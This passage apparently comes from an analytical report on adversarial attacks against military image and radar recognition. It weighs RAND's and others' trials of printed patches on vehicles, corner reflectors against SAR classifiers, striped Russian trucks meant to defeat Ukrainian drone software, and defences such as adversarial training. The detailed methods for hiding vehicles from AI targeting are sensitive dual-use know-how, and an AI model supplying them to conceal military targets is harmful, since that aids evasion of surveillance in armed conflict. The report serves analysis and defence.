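| 30 frames (1 second) | 100 seconds |
| 300 frames (10 seconds) | 17 minutes |

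A vehicle that takes two minutes to cross open ground would thus be exposed about 36 times in the first case, but might well cross unseen in the last.

Longer exposures are rarer but more useful to the defender. A detection in a single frame looks like a false alarm, so a tracking program may wait for several before it reports a vehicle. Suppose it requires three detections within five frames. If the attack succeeds on 99% of frames and its failures are independent, that would happen only about once every hour and a half. If the failures come in runs of 30 frames, it would happen about every 100 seconds. RAND's claim that one detection every 3.3 seconds is enough for an accurate track therefore depends on a program that accepts isolated detections, and such a program would also follow many false alarms. The claim holds up much better against a weaker attack. If the patch works on 90% of frames,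 even independent failures would satisfy the three-in-five rule every few seconds.

A 99% average is worst for the defender if it hides large differences between situations. A patch might work in every frame from most directions and fail in every frame from a few, so a drone in the wrong place would never detect the vehicle, however long it watched. The evidence suggests that failures do cluster by viewpoint. RAND's own patches stopped working above a certain height, and success in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation varied greatly with height and angle. For the same reason, Shrestha's team treats repeated views of one parked vehicle as related when calculating most of its margins of error. A drone that circles the target would gain more from its changing viewpoint than from its frame rate.

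### RAND's conclusion and the evidence from other trials

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US military applications than academic research implies. These attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out in the field, and cheaper methods often work better. Hartnett and colleagues say patches are not a major threat to the analysis of overhead images for now, but they do not claim that every physical attack would fail.

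The Jeep test supports only part of this conclusion, because the team did little to prepare the patches for field conditions. It optimised only one patch at varying sizes and none at varying angles or brightness, although Athalye and colleagues had already shown with their turtle how to include such variation. The team also had limited computing power and tried only one method of attack.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, prepared more thoroughly. To hide cars from a YOLOv3 car detector, they optimised patches to lower the highest objectness score it gave to anything in the image. During optimisation they varied the size, rotation, brightness, contrast and weather, and favoured printable colours. They put prints of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and photographed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres and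 from a drone at 60 metres. In one example, the scores of two parked cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, give fuller results. However, their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and the sites, heights and patch sizes match, so the two papers probably describe the same field trial. The table below gives the average objectness score with a patch as a share of the average score without one. Each figure is for one combination of car and conditions:

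| Place and patch | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Street from 40 m, patch on the roof | 20%, 25%, 26%, 29%, 29%, 34% |
| Street from 40 m, strips on the ground around the car | 43%, 75% |
| Car park from 60 m, patch on the roof, shade | 21% |
| Car park from 60 m, patch on the roof, sun | 51%, 75% |

With a roof patch, a car that originally scored 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.31 on the street, well below a threshold of 0.5. In the sunny car park it would score 0.46 with one patch and 0.67 with the other, so the second patch would probably fail to hide it. The printed strips did worse than the roof patches, although Woo and Lee found the strips better at lowering the score in digital tests. This is probably because a roof patch moves with the car, whereas small errors in placing the strips change the pattern around the car.

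Some patches in this trial worked from 60 metres, or nearly 200 feet, which contradicts RAND's claim that printed patches fail above about 100 feet. The trial does not resolve the objection that an attacker cannot control the camera's position, because Du and colleagues optimised each patch on 500 to 780 photographs of the same place, taken from the same height as in the test. They also had full access to the detector. An army would rarely know this much about an enemy drone and its flight path. The physical results also include no random patches for comparison. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random patch on the roof lowered mAP from 0.56 to 0.20 and an optimised one to 0.06, so covering the roof with any patch could account for much of the physical effect too.

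Woo and Lee also report that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation makes patches less effective, based on their main measure, the average drop in objectness score. However, the patches optimised with simulated weather lowered mAP more in all six comparisons. An attacker who expects bad weather therefore has no clear reason to leave out the simulation.

Shrestha and colleagues provide the strongest support for RAND among the 2026 studies. They compared each optimised patch with an ordinary decal of the same size, and on four detectors the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate. They had full access to only one of the four, and even on that one the gain was below two points. On segmentation networks the optimised pattern added between 1 and 60 points in the main comparison, so patches might be more dangerous to systems that use these networks.

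In the same study, the team optimised a separate printable patch for each of 24 images of vehicles seen from above, and all 24 succeeded. A single patch for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42% of those images. An attacker who can alter the video could in principle make a new pattern for every frame, but one who prints a patch has to use the same pattern throughout. The gap between the two results supports RAND's view that physical attacks are much harder than digital ones.

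Shrestha and colleagues also tested printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed at distances that simulate a drone's height. No patch hid a vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated height range. One of two attempts succeeded at the closest distance, which was outside that range. From the 21 pairs, the team calculates with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most 13.3%. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they come from only seven camera positions. If each position counts once, the limit rises to 35%. The test is therefore too small to show that printed patches fail, and it did not include a full-size vehicle outdoors.

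An attacker can account for the camera's position more easily when the camera is fixed. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial detectors, assumes printed patches on car roofs beneath a stationary traffic camera. An attacker can then photograph the scene from a similar position and optimise the patch for that view. The study regards attacks that transfer from another model as the most practical, since they do not require access to the defender's model. A camera on a mast at a port or a base has the same weakness, whereas RAND's objection applies mainly to drones and aircraft that change their height and angle.

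Camouflage over the whole vehicle could overcome the problem of viewing angle, because some of the pattern would face the camera from any side. It would also be larger than a roof patch, so more of its detail would survive at a distance. Du and colleagues reviewed earlier work on such patterns for cars and found that researchers had tested them only in simulators and on toy cars. Shrestha and colleagues treat whole-vehicle camouflage as a separate kind of attack and did not test it, so their results on flat decals do not rule out that it could work. But the painter would still have to choose one pattern for all distances, backgrounds and detectors.

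RAND's objection that simpler methods may work as well remains largely unanswered, because none of these studies compares its patches with a tarpaulin or a camouflage net. Shrestha and colleagues came closest by testing a plain grey square on the vehicles. On one segmentation network, the square succeeded in 8.2% of cases, compared with 12.7% for the optimised, printable patch of the same size.

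## Attacks on target recognition in radar images

The US forces in RAND's scenario also search for the enemy asset with SAR. A printed patch would not fool this sensor, so Zhang and colleagues at RAND separately simulated an attacker who uses metal reflectors.

People find SAR images hard to read, so it is tempting to give the work to a neural network. The RAND team notes that analysts need special training and that a layperson probably could not tell different military vehicles apart in SAR images. There is also a lot of imagery to read. ICEYE operated 48 SAR satellites in June 2025 and Capella Space seven, according to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*. Lemeire, Law and colleagues point out that relying on software also helps an attacker, who has less need to make a change look natural if people cannot easily interpret the image.

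### How echoes combine in a pixel

Each pixel of a SAR image combines the echoes from all the reflecting points in a small area of ground. The echoes are waves, so they can strengthen or cancel one another. In simplified form, the strength of a pixel is:

$$A = \left|\sum_k a_k\, e^{\,i\,4\pi r_k/\lambda}\right|$$

Here $a_k$ is the strength of the echo from point *k*, $r_k$ is the point's distance from the radar and λ is the wavelength. Suppose a pixel contains two points with echoes of strength 1, and the wavelength is 3.1 centimetres. If both points are equally far from the radar, the pixel has a strength of 2. If one is eight millimetres further away, its echo travels about half a wavelength further, so the two waves nearly cancel and the pixel is almost black. This is why the same tank can look different from a slightly different angle, and why a plain field looks grainy.

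An attacker has to change the radar echoes themselves, and adding one is easy. According to RAND, a one-foot corner reflector, which consists of three metal plates at right angles, has a radar cross section of 500 square metres. It therefore returns as strong an echo as a metal sphere 25 metres across.

The TNO overlay changes every pixel, which would require altering the echoes of the whole landscape. Researchers have therefore turned to changes close to the target, which seem more feasible. According to *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022), existing methods for detecting attacks generally do much worse against these local changes.

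### Why MSTAR makes networks look good

Much of the research on vehicles uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public collection of radar images that the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory created in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, a howitzer, a truck and a bulldozer. Lemeire and colleagues trained five networks on it, and each labelled between 98.8% and 99.7% of the test images correctly.

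These networks have a much easier task than networks that must search a landscape for vehicles. As RAND points out, each vehicle has already been found, cropped out and centred. Every image also shows one of the ten types, so the network never has to reject other objects, such as a farm trailer or a shed.

A network may also recognise the T-72 partly by the ground around it, because all the pictures of a given type show the same scene from different angles. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *SRAW-Attack* that SAR networks tend to rely too much on the background. A simple check would be to blank out the vehicle in each test picture and count how often the network still names it correctly.

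Many test pictures are also nearly identical to training pictures. MSTAR has 299 pictures of the T-62 from one radar elevation, about one every 1.2° around the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues used 70% of the pictures for training. If they chose these at random, about 91% of the test pictures have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. An accuracy of 99% therefore shows that a network can recognise a particular tank in a particular field, but not that it would recognise another tank of the same type at the edge of a wood.

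### Digital attacks on vehicles and ships

Digital attacks on MSTAR networks often succeed even when the attacker does not have the network. *MAS-PD* describes a method for making perturbations that transfer between networks. It is designed mainly for vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate. On average, the perturbations succeeded in 69% of cases against vision transformers and 67% against convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet. Four earlier methods averaged no more than 50% against vision transformers and less than 40% against convolutional networks.

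These rates may overstate how often the attacks would succeed against a military system. If networks trained on MSTAR all learn the same background cues, an attack that disturbs those cues will transfer easily among them. It might be much less effective against a network trained on secret images of many different places.

Oveis, Meucci and colleagues, in *Advancing Radar Cybersecurity*, attacked a network that classifies ships in images from the Sentinel-1 radar satellite. The network was trained on only 507 images to distinguish bulk carriers, container ships and tankers. The team tested it on 360 images that it had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy further with each increase in perturbation size.

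In one example, the network gave a ship the correct label up to a perturbation of 0.01, a wrong label at 0.02 and 0.04, and a different wrong label from 0.06 upwards. An attacker who only tries to increase the error therefore cannot rely on getting a particular false label. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps. All three classes were merchant ships, so the test does not show whether a warship could be mistaken for a merchant ship.

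The attack also affected LIME, a program meant to explain a network's decisions. LIME hides parts of an image, records how the network's output changes and highlights the parts that mattered most. Its explanations could vary greatly under attack, so an operator who used one to check a suspicious label might gain false confidence in that label.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a detector instead of a classifier. Their patch darkens the ship itself in an optimised pattern, which is less conspicuous than pasting a patch over it. They compared it with three earlier patches on 100 SAR images, using a YOLOv5 detector to which the attacker had full access:

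| Patch | mAP | Ships missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 4% | 0.04 |
| DPatch | 0.90 | 7% | 0.05 |
| RobustDPatch | 0.92 | 9% | 0.14 |
| Brown and colleagues' patch, adapted | 0.64 | 30% | 0.67 |
| New darkening patch | 0.37 | 41% | 1.02 |

Under the new attack, the detector still found 59% of the ships, but it also produced about one false detection per image. RobustDPatch, the method RAND used for its Jeep patches, had little effect here. The comparison favours the new patch, however, because the team used the correct labels to place it over the ships but put the others at random positions. The team also did not test simply darkening the ships by the same average amount, so it is unclear how much the optimised pattern contributes.

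Zhang, Qin and Wang call the attack "physically realizable" because a jamming transmitter could in principle weaken the ship's echoes. They did not simulate such a signal and only subtracted the patch from the finished images. Weakening an echo is much harder than adding one, because the jamming wave has to arrive almost exactly half a wavelength out of step with the echo. If the two waves are equally strong and the timing is off by more than a sixth of a wavelength, the combined signal is stronger than the original echo. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, the transmitter would have to keep this error below five millimetres while the ship moves and rolls.

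RaLP (2024), another patch method, raises the same question. *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a Chinese review of attacks on SAR target recognition, lists it among methods that insert a patch into the SAR image. Inserting a patch into the image is different from changing the radar echoes used to form it.

### RAND's simulation of corner reflectors

The RAND team simulated something an enemy could actually put on a vehicle. It used a version of MSTAR in which the cropped vehicle pictures are pasted into larger SAR landscapes, so that a detector has to find the vehicles as well as name them. The team trained a detector called RetinaNet on these scenes, calculated the echo of a one-foot corner reflector and added it to the test images:

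| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 0.57 |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles | 0.32 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 0.57 |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles, after retraining | 0.56 |

Even without reflectors, the detector scored far below the 99% that networks reach on cropped pictures. The two figures measure different things, but the gap fits the team's view that finding and naming vehicles in a landscape is much harder than classifying cropped pictures of them.

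The score also drops when the detector labels a T-72 as a "T-62", so the fall from 0.57 to 0.32 does not measure how many vehicles the reflectors hid. In RAND's scenario that mistake would hardly matter, because a person would still receive a report of a tank. The share of vehicles that the detector missed altogether would better measure how well reflectors conceal them.

The result for random positions shows that a bright spot elsewhere does not stop the detector from recognising the vehicles. This result does not rule out false alarms, because low-confidence false boxes have little effect on mAP. An enemy might scatter reflectors to keep analysts busy, but the team did not include decoys in its study.

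Retraining almost completely restored the score, and the RAND team concludes that placing reflectors on a vehicle to hide it is a poor tactic. But the team tested the retrained detector on the same kind of reflector it was trained on, in the same central position. The team did not optimise that position against the network in the main test, so the result is little evidence about reflectors arranged to exploit the network's weaknesses. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on universal overlays, for example, it gained little protection against newly computed ones. The RAND team also does not report how well the retrained detector recognised vehicles without reflectors.

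The simulated reflectors may have been too bright. The team calculated the reflectors' echo for a Ku-band radar, but the MSTAR images come from an X-band radar, whose longer wavelength makes the same reflector's echo about 1.5 to 3.5 times weaker. However, the team did not test larger reflectors and expects that large enough ones could obscure everything around them.

### Simulated attacks from unknown directions

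Lemeire and colleagues optimised the arrangement of reflectors against the network. Earlier simulations had assumed that the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will look, which an army would rarely know about an enemy satellite or aircraft. The team instead searched for arrangements that work on average from many directions, similar to the way Athalye and colleagues designed their turtle. The table shows how often the reflectors changed a correct label on MSTAR pictures to a wrong one:

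| Reflectors | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Four, random arrangement | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | 82.2% |

The random arrangement also covered all directions, so the difference between 7.4% and 69.1% comes mainly from optimisation. This is stronger evidence of a weakness in the network than RAND's result, because RAND's reflectors may have worked mostly by covering the vehicle's own echoes. More reflectors made the attack more effective but also more conspicuous.

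These figures are for an attacker who has the network and knows the radar's technical specifications. Some attacks also worked on networks they weren't optimised against. Reflectors optimised against AConvNet changed 77% of AlexNet's labels. Attacks optimised against most other networks transferred less well, and all the networks were trained on the same MSTAR images. Any wrong label counted as a success, so the 69.1% includes tanks mistaken for other tanks. The study doesn't test whether an attacker could get a tank labelled as the truck or the bulldozer.

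To simulate the attack, the team added the calculated image of the reflectors to a recorded image of the vehicle:

$$O(S+R) \approx O(S) + O(R)$$

*S* is the original scene, *R* is the set of reflectors and *O* is the process of recording the echoes and turning them into an image. The approximation ignores pulses that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle, and it ignores that a reflector can block parts of the vehicle. MSTAR's brightness scale is relative, so the team had to assume how bright the reflectors would look. They made a reflector facing the radar half as bright as the brightest points of a typical vehicle. If real reflectors looked much fainter, the attack would probably be weaker.

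Other simulations have more basic problems. Lemeire and colleagues criticise one method because it places reflectors in radar shadow, the area behind an object that the pulses do not reach, where a reflector would return no echo. Another method needs material-property data that are rarely available. The Chinese review calls this whole group of attacks "pseudo-physical".

Lemeire and colleagues reported in November 2025 that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system and that all evaluations were simulations. The darkening patch of April 2026 has not been physically demonstrated either. Armed forces may have run secret trials, but the published evidence includes no measurements with a real radar.

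### Whether the network adds a new weakness

RAND's argument that adversarial attacks add little is based on more than the reflector simulation. To change a SAR image without access to the computer, an attacker has to reflect the radar's pulses or transmit signals. Reflectors produce bright spots that ordinary image-processing software can find, and these might prompt the defender to send a camera or ask an analyst to look. A transmitter that records and replays radar pulses can put noise or false objects anywhere in the image, so it could deceive analysts as well as software. An attacker who had one would gain nothing by limiting it to signals that fool only a neural network.

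The argument is convincing for an enemy with such a transmitter, but RAND did not test any and notes that they require very accurate tracking of the radar. Many opponents will not have this equipment, while a few small reflectors are cheap and portable. For these opponents, an attack that fools only the network could be worthwhile, especially in RAND's own scenario, where people see only what the networks report and so cannot recognise a vehicle the networks have missed.

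RAND argues that the reflectors would give the vehicle away, but that depends on the surroundings. A few unexplained bright spots in an empty desert justify a closer look, but in a town or a port, buildings, cranes and parked cars produce so many that an alarm for each would be useless. RAND also studied only attempts to hide vehicles, and a vehicle mislabelled as something else would attract less suspicion than a missing one.

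The conclusion also does not cover digital attacks. Oveis and colleagues think the network's input is probably well protected, but point out that images must reach it through some interface. An attacker with access to that interface could use the perturbations that work so well on MSTAR, without having to control any echoes.

A flight test could settle much of the dispute about reflectors. Researchers could park several vehicles in different places, image them from a SAR aircraft with and without reflectors beside them, and give the images to both a network and trained analysts. None of these studies reports showing its altered images to analysts, so there is no measurement of how much better analysts would do than the network.

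## Striped military trucks in Ukraine in 2026

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks painted with bold stripes began to appear on social media. Experts think the stripes are meant to hide the trucks from Ukrainian drones that use neural networks to find targets. If they are right, the stripes are a physical adversarial attack used in a real war, although a much cruder one than those in the experiments on ships and vehicles. Painting them requires neither a copy of the drone's network nor any optimisation.

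### What the photographs show

Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes pictures of two heavy trucks, the Ural and the KAMAZ, in two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns cover nearly the whole vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The white paint may lie directly on the usual dark green or on a layer of black.

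The broadcaster RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might have developed from the stripes, which would mean that the painters were already changing their patterns to stay ahead of Ukrainian software. The dates give this little support, because Newdick described both patterns on 1 June, within days of the first pictures. Different workshops may have used different patterns from the start.

The purpose of the paint is inferred. The Russian news site www1.ru, in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), reports that a KAMAZ truck was adapted to counter the cameras of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone, but cites only "available information". Newdick reasons from the look of the paint and the growing use of machine vision in Ukrainian drones. The inference is plausible because the stripes make a truck easier for people to see and would be a poor choice against a human pilot. None of these reports gives the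 number of trucks painted this way. An Economist article, published in Spanish by Infobae, reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptor drones.

### How Ukrainian drones find a truck

The trucks were under heavy attack when the paint appeared. According to NDTV, open-source analysts had located about 150 strikes on fuel tankers, trucks and other vehicles since early May, and they believe many more went unrecorded. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps explains the method in Altman's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026). Each unit takes a section of road and hunts for vehicles up to 250 kilometres away with fixed-wing drones, including Hornets. The software can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator, so a unit can fly several drones at once.

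Ukrainian sources describe the human role differently. A spokesman for Brave1, a government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". The Azov officer said that a person usually makes the final decision and that this is his unit's policy, but that the process can run without one if necessary. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), the defence ministry says that an operator flies the drone to a target area, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting. All three statements could be true if a person authorises attacks on a type of target in a given area beforehand, in which case nobody would have to look at the individual truck.

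The effect of the paint depends on how closely a person watches the drone's video, because a person who sees the truck will recognise it. Suppose the software flags 90% of plain trucks but only 50% of striped ones, while an operator watching a single feed notices 80% of plain trucks and 95% of striped ones. If detection by either is enough, and their misses are independent, together they find about 98% of both kinds. An operator with six feeds can watch each one only a sixth of the time, and so notices about 13% of plain trucks and 16% of striped ones. Together, the software and operator then find 91% of plain trucks but only 58% of striped ones. The Economist reports that people still steer most combat drones remotely, so the paint may do little at present and become more useful as each operator supervises more drones.

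Newdick also expects the paint to matter mainly during the search. On the Hornet, the operator picks an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. Once the object is picked, the drone only has to follow it from frame to frame, which strong stripes might make easier.

It is also unclear whether these drones rely on a single sensor. The ministry claims that the software distinguishes real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but does not say which drones carry thermal cameras. An expert commenting in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) likewise says the paint's value depends on how the drones combine visible and thermal images. United24 Media, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that paint patterns have no effect on thermal cameras, which is probably too strong. White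 paint absorbs less sunlight than dark green, so on a sunny day the white stripes stay cooler and the pattern could show up in a thermal image, though it would mostly fade at night.

### Paint that the network has not seen

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a network associates colours, patterns and textures, among other features, with a label. If the training pictures show only green trucks, the network may learn to treat that colour as a feature of trucks. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas describes the painted trucks as out-of-distribution inputs.

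The painter cannot control which label the classifier assigns, but any failure to recognise the truck as military protects it from the software. The classifier might label it a bus, or score it below the confidence threshold for a military truck.

Ukraine cannot simply loosen its software's criteria for identifying a military truck, because civilian vehicles use these roads too. De Cubber points out that a network trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. A network that accepts only vehicles very similar to its training pictures protects civilians better, but it is also more likely to miss a military vehicle with unusual paint.

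It is unclear whether stripes are unusual enough to mislead a detector. A checkerboard on a frigate did not mislead the Norwegian classifiers, but a large random patch hid many cars from one of RAND's detectors. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measured detection rate for a striped truck. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by filming the same truck from a drone in plain green, in stripes and in random blotches, then running the videos through several public detectors. The results would show whether the idea works at all, but not how Ukraine's own software performs.

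The closest measurements come from the Dutch institute TNO. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), averaged over strict overlap requirements, was 0.87 on vehicles without camouflage, 0.60 on vehicles under nets and 0.54 on vehicles covered in branches and other foliage. It was 0.75 on vehicles with multi-spectral covers, which are designed to conceal a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The team attributes the difference to nets and foliage breaking up the vehicle's outline, while the covers mainly change its surface.

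Stripes also leave the outline intact, so this evidence suggests they might do only moderate damage. But the comparison is loose. Stripes have far more contrast than military covers, and high contrast could create false edges that hide the real ones. The team had pictures of only four vehicle types with multi-spectral covers, against seven with the other camouflage, so part of the difference may come from the vehicles. The photographs were also mostly close-ups from the ground, where vehicles were easy to find but similar types were hard to tell apart. A drone over a road has to find a small object from above, but it may not need to identify the type of truck.

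### Tyres on bombers and Marines under a box

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings. CNN could not verify the reason, but experts suggested the tyres might help protect the aircraft from drones or make them less visible (Cotovio and Mezzofiore, *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*). The War Zone proposed early on that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare images of a target with stored ones, but said it was unknown whether the tyres worked.

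A year later, the same outlet's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* considered this explanation confirmed. It relied on a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said at a public discussion in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Her remark is good evidence that a well-informed official believed the trick can work on some models. However, she gave no test results, and the effect of tyres on software does not establish why Russia put them there. An image-matching missile also need not use a neural network, so the tyres may work differently from the stripes.

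Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test of a person detector that US Marines had helped engineers train by walking around for days. Eight of the Marines then tried to reach the detector from 300 metres away without setting it off. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight reached it undetected. They had no access to the network's weights and only had to move or look unlike the people in its training data. This demonstrates the vulnerability more directly than the trucks or the tyres because someone observed the result, but it is an anecdote Scharre heard from an official, with few participants and no published data.

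Russian troops have since tried the opposite, giving the drones more to detect. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes roadside pickup trucks with uniformed dummies and mock machine guns, probably meant to distract drones that use machine vision. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether this works. A dummy has no body heat, so a thermal camera should often expose it.

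### Retraining against repainting

Once the drone's developers have pictures of striped trucks, they can label them "truck" and add them to the training data. After retraining, the stripes should no longer give the trucks an advantage. The other side can respond with a new pattern. Humphreys expects this cycle and thinks each round of retraining would take thousands of images.

Stein and colleagues' results suggest that developers could manage with very few real ones. The team used an image-editing model to add camouflage to its existing photographs, and trained new detectors on a mixture of three parts original pictures and one part edited ones. For comparison, it trained another detector on pictures with plain black bars drawn across them:

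| Added to the training pictures | Foliage | Nets | Multi-spectral covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Black bars | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Edited camouflage | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Edited camouflage, editing model adjusted with real examples | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Training on the edited pictures recovered more than half of the performance lost to foliage and nets, and the detectors still did as well as before on vehicles without camouflage. The pictures did not help with multi-spectral covers until the team adjusted the editing model with 14 pictures of real covers, and even then the gain was within the variation between training runs. Zebra stripes are probably easier to imitate than these covers, since a simple program can draw them on a photograph. Training on the black bars also helped a little with nets and branches, although the bars look nothing like either.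 A detector trained on many kinds of disruption may therefore perform better on a new one.

How long a pattern protects a truck depends mainly on two intervals. If *r* is the time from a pattern's first appearance until the drones carry retrained software, and *p* is the time between one pattern and the next, the share of time during which the paint works is:

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

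Moore described the worst case for the drones, in which retraining takes six months and the enemy changes the covering the next day, so the software never catches up. If retraining takes two weeks and a new pattern appears every 60 days, the paint works for 14 of those 60 days, or 23% of the time.

The formula assumes that every truck changes its paint overnight. If repainting the fleet at a steady pace takes 60 days, only 23% of the trucks get the new pattern before the drones are updated, and those trucks benefit for a week on average. Drone developers have the advantage because they can copy new software to every new drone. The Hornet costs a reported $6,000 and flies only one attack, so replacements can carry the latest version. Painters could respond by giving each truck its own pattern from the start. Newdick considers it unclear how hard an endless variety of patterns would be to overcome.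 He also notes that drones could be trained to look for such paint, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. A striped truck would then be easier to tell from civilian traffic than a green one.

Ukrainian developers can also learn more quickly than the Russian army whether a pattern works. They can look for striped trucks in their drones' recordings and check whether the software marked them, while the Russian army mainly sees which trucks come back. Suppose drones hit 2% of plain trucks on each trip and the paint halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the army would need about 2,300 trips by painted trucks and as many by plain ones, and the drones may have new software by then.

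Moore proposes letting the soldiers who first notice a change label the new pictures and start the retraining themselves. The Azov officer makes a related argument that every unit needs its own workshop, because equipment can become obsolete within three months. But his examples are navigation and radio links, and he does not say whether a unit can retrain the recognition software of a US-made drone or has to wait for the manufacturer.

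Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not discuss specifics. The agency told The Economist that Ukraine is adapting faster. In an interview published on 9 June, the Azov officer said no Russian countermeasure was protecting the supply routes, which would include the nets and shotgun crews along the roads as well as the paint. Both Brave1 and the officer have an interest in saying that Russian countermeasures are failing, and the officer was speaking less than two weeks after the first reports of striped trucks. The located strikes cannot show whether the paint works without figures on how many painted and plain trucks used the roads and how many of each the drones hit.

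Retraining would help less if Russia recovered the recognition software from a captured drone, because Russian engineers could then optimise a pattern against the actual network instead of guessing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that retraining a network gave it little protection against newly computed overlays.

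## Making a single-sensor classifier harder to fool

Adding pictures of striped trucks to the training set protects a network only against that pattern. Adversarial training is meant to prepare the network for attacks that nobody has used yet. At every step, the training software alters the pictures to fool the network, then adjusts the network to label them correctly.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested calculations:

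$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training solves two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem searches the allowed changes *S* for the change δ that raises the loss *L* the most, usually with projected gradient descent. The outer problem adjusts the weights θ to keep that worst loss low on average over the training images. Training repeats the search for every batch because the worst change depends on the current weights.

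The linear warship model helps to explain how this training changes the weights. Its score fell from +3 to −3.27 because all 10,000 pixels had a weight of +0.02 or −0.02. Suppose that adversarial training leaves only 500 pixels around the gun turret, with weights of 0.1, and sets the others to zero. The same warship might then score +2.5. An attack that changes each of the 500 pixels by eight brightness steps lowers the score by 500 × 0.1 × 8/255, or 1.57, to +0.93. The score is still positive, so the label remains "warship", although the confidence drops from 92% to 72%. However, the model no longer uses the faint clues in the other 9,500 pixels, so it will misjudge some warships whose turret is out of view.

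RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers, measures both effects on CIFAR-10. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks that can change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps. In a 2024 copy of the ranking, which Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*, the best network labels 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly and 71.07% of attacked ones, so the attacks make almost a quarter of its correct labels wrong. The best ordinary networks label nearly all unaltered pictures correctly but hardly any attacked ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the accuracy under attack to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and the current record may be somewhat higher.

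With ten attack steps per batch, adversarial training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. The network that scored 71.07% also learned from 50 million synthetic images, a thousand for each real training picture in CIFAR-10. A navy with a few hundred photographs of attack boats would have to generate many more convincing ones.

Adversarial training protects only against the changes in *S*. The TNO team also limited its video overlay to eight steps per pixel, so adversarial training suits that attack well. Paint and printed patches change pixels by much more. Developers can include them in training too, but the software must then also search for the most damaging position, size and angle. RobustBench ranks classifiers on tiny pictures, so a score of 71% or 74% there does not predict how well a detector will find boats in a harbour.

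### Altering the image before it reaches the network

It takes much less computation to filter each image, for example by blurring it, compressing it or rounding its brightness values, in the hope of erasing a faint perturbation. The linear model shows why rounding doesn't work. If the software rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32, a change of eight steps disappears in about three quarters of the pixels. In the rest, it pushes the brightness over a rounding boundary and the pixel jumps by 32 steps. If the image's brightness values are spread evenly, the average change is still eight steps, so the warship's score still falls by about 6.27.

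Rounding stops a careless attacker. A very small change to one pixel almost never alters the rounded image, so the calculated gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. But the attacker can leave the rounding out of the calculation, and the resulting change will work on the rounded images too. Blurring and compression remove fine patterns more effectively, but they also remove details that help tell distant boats apart, and an attacker can respond with a coarser pattern.

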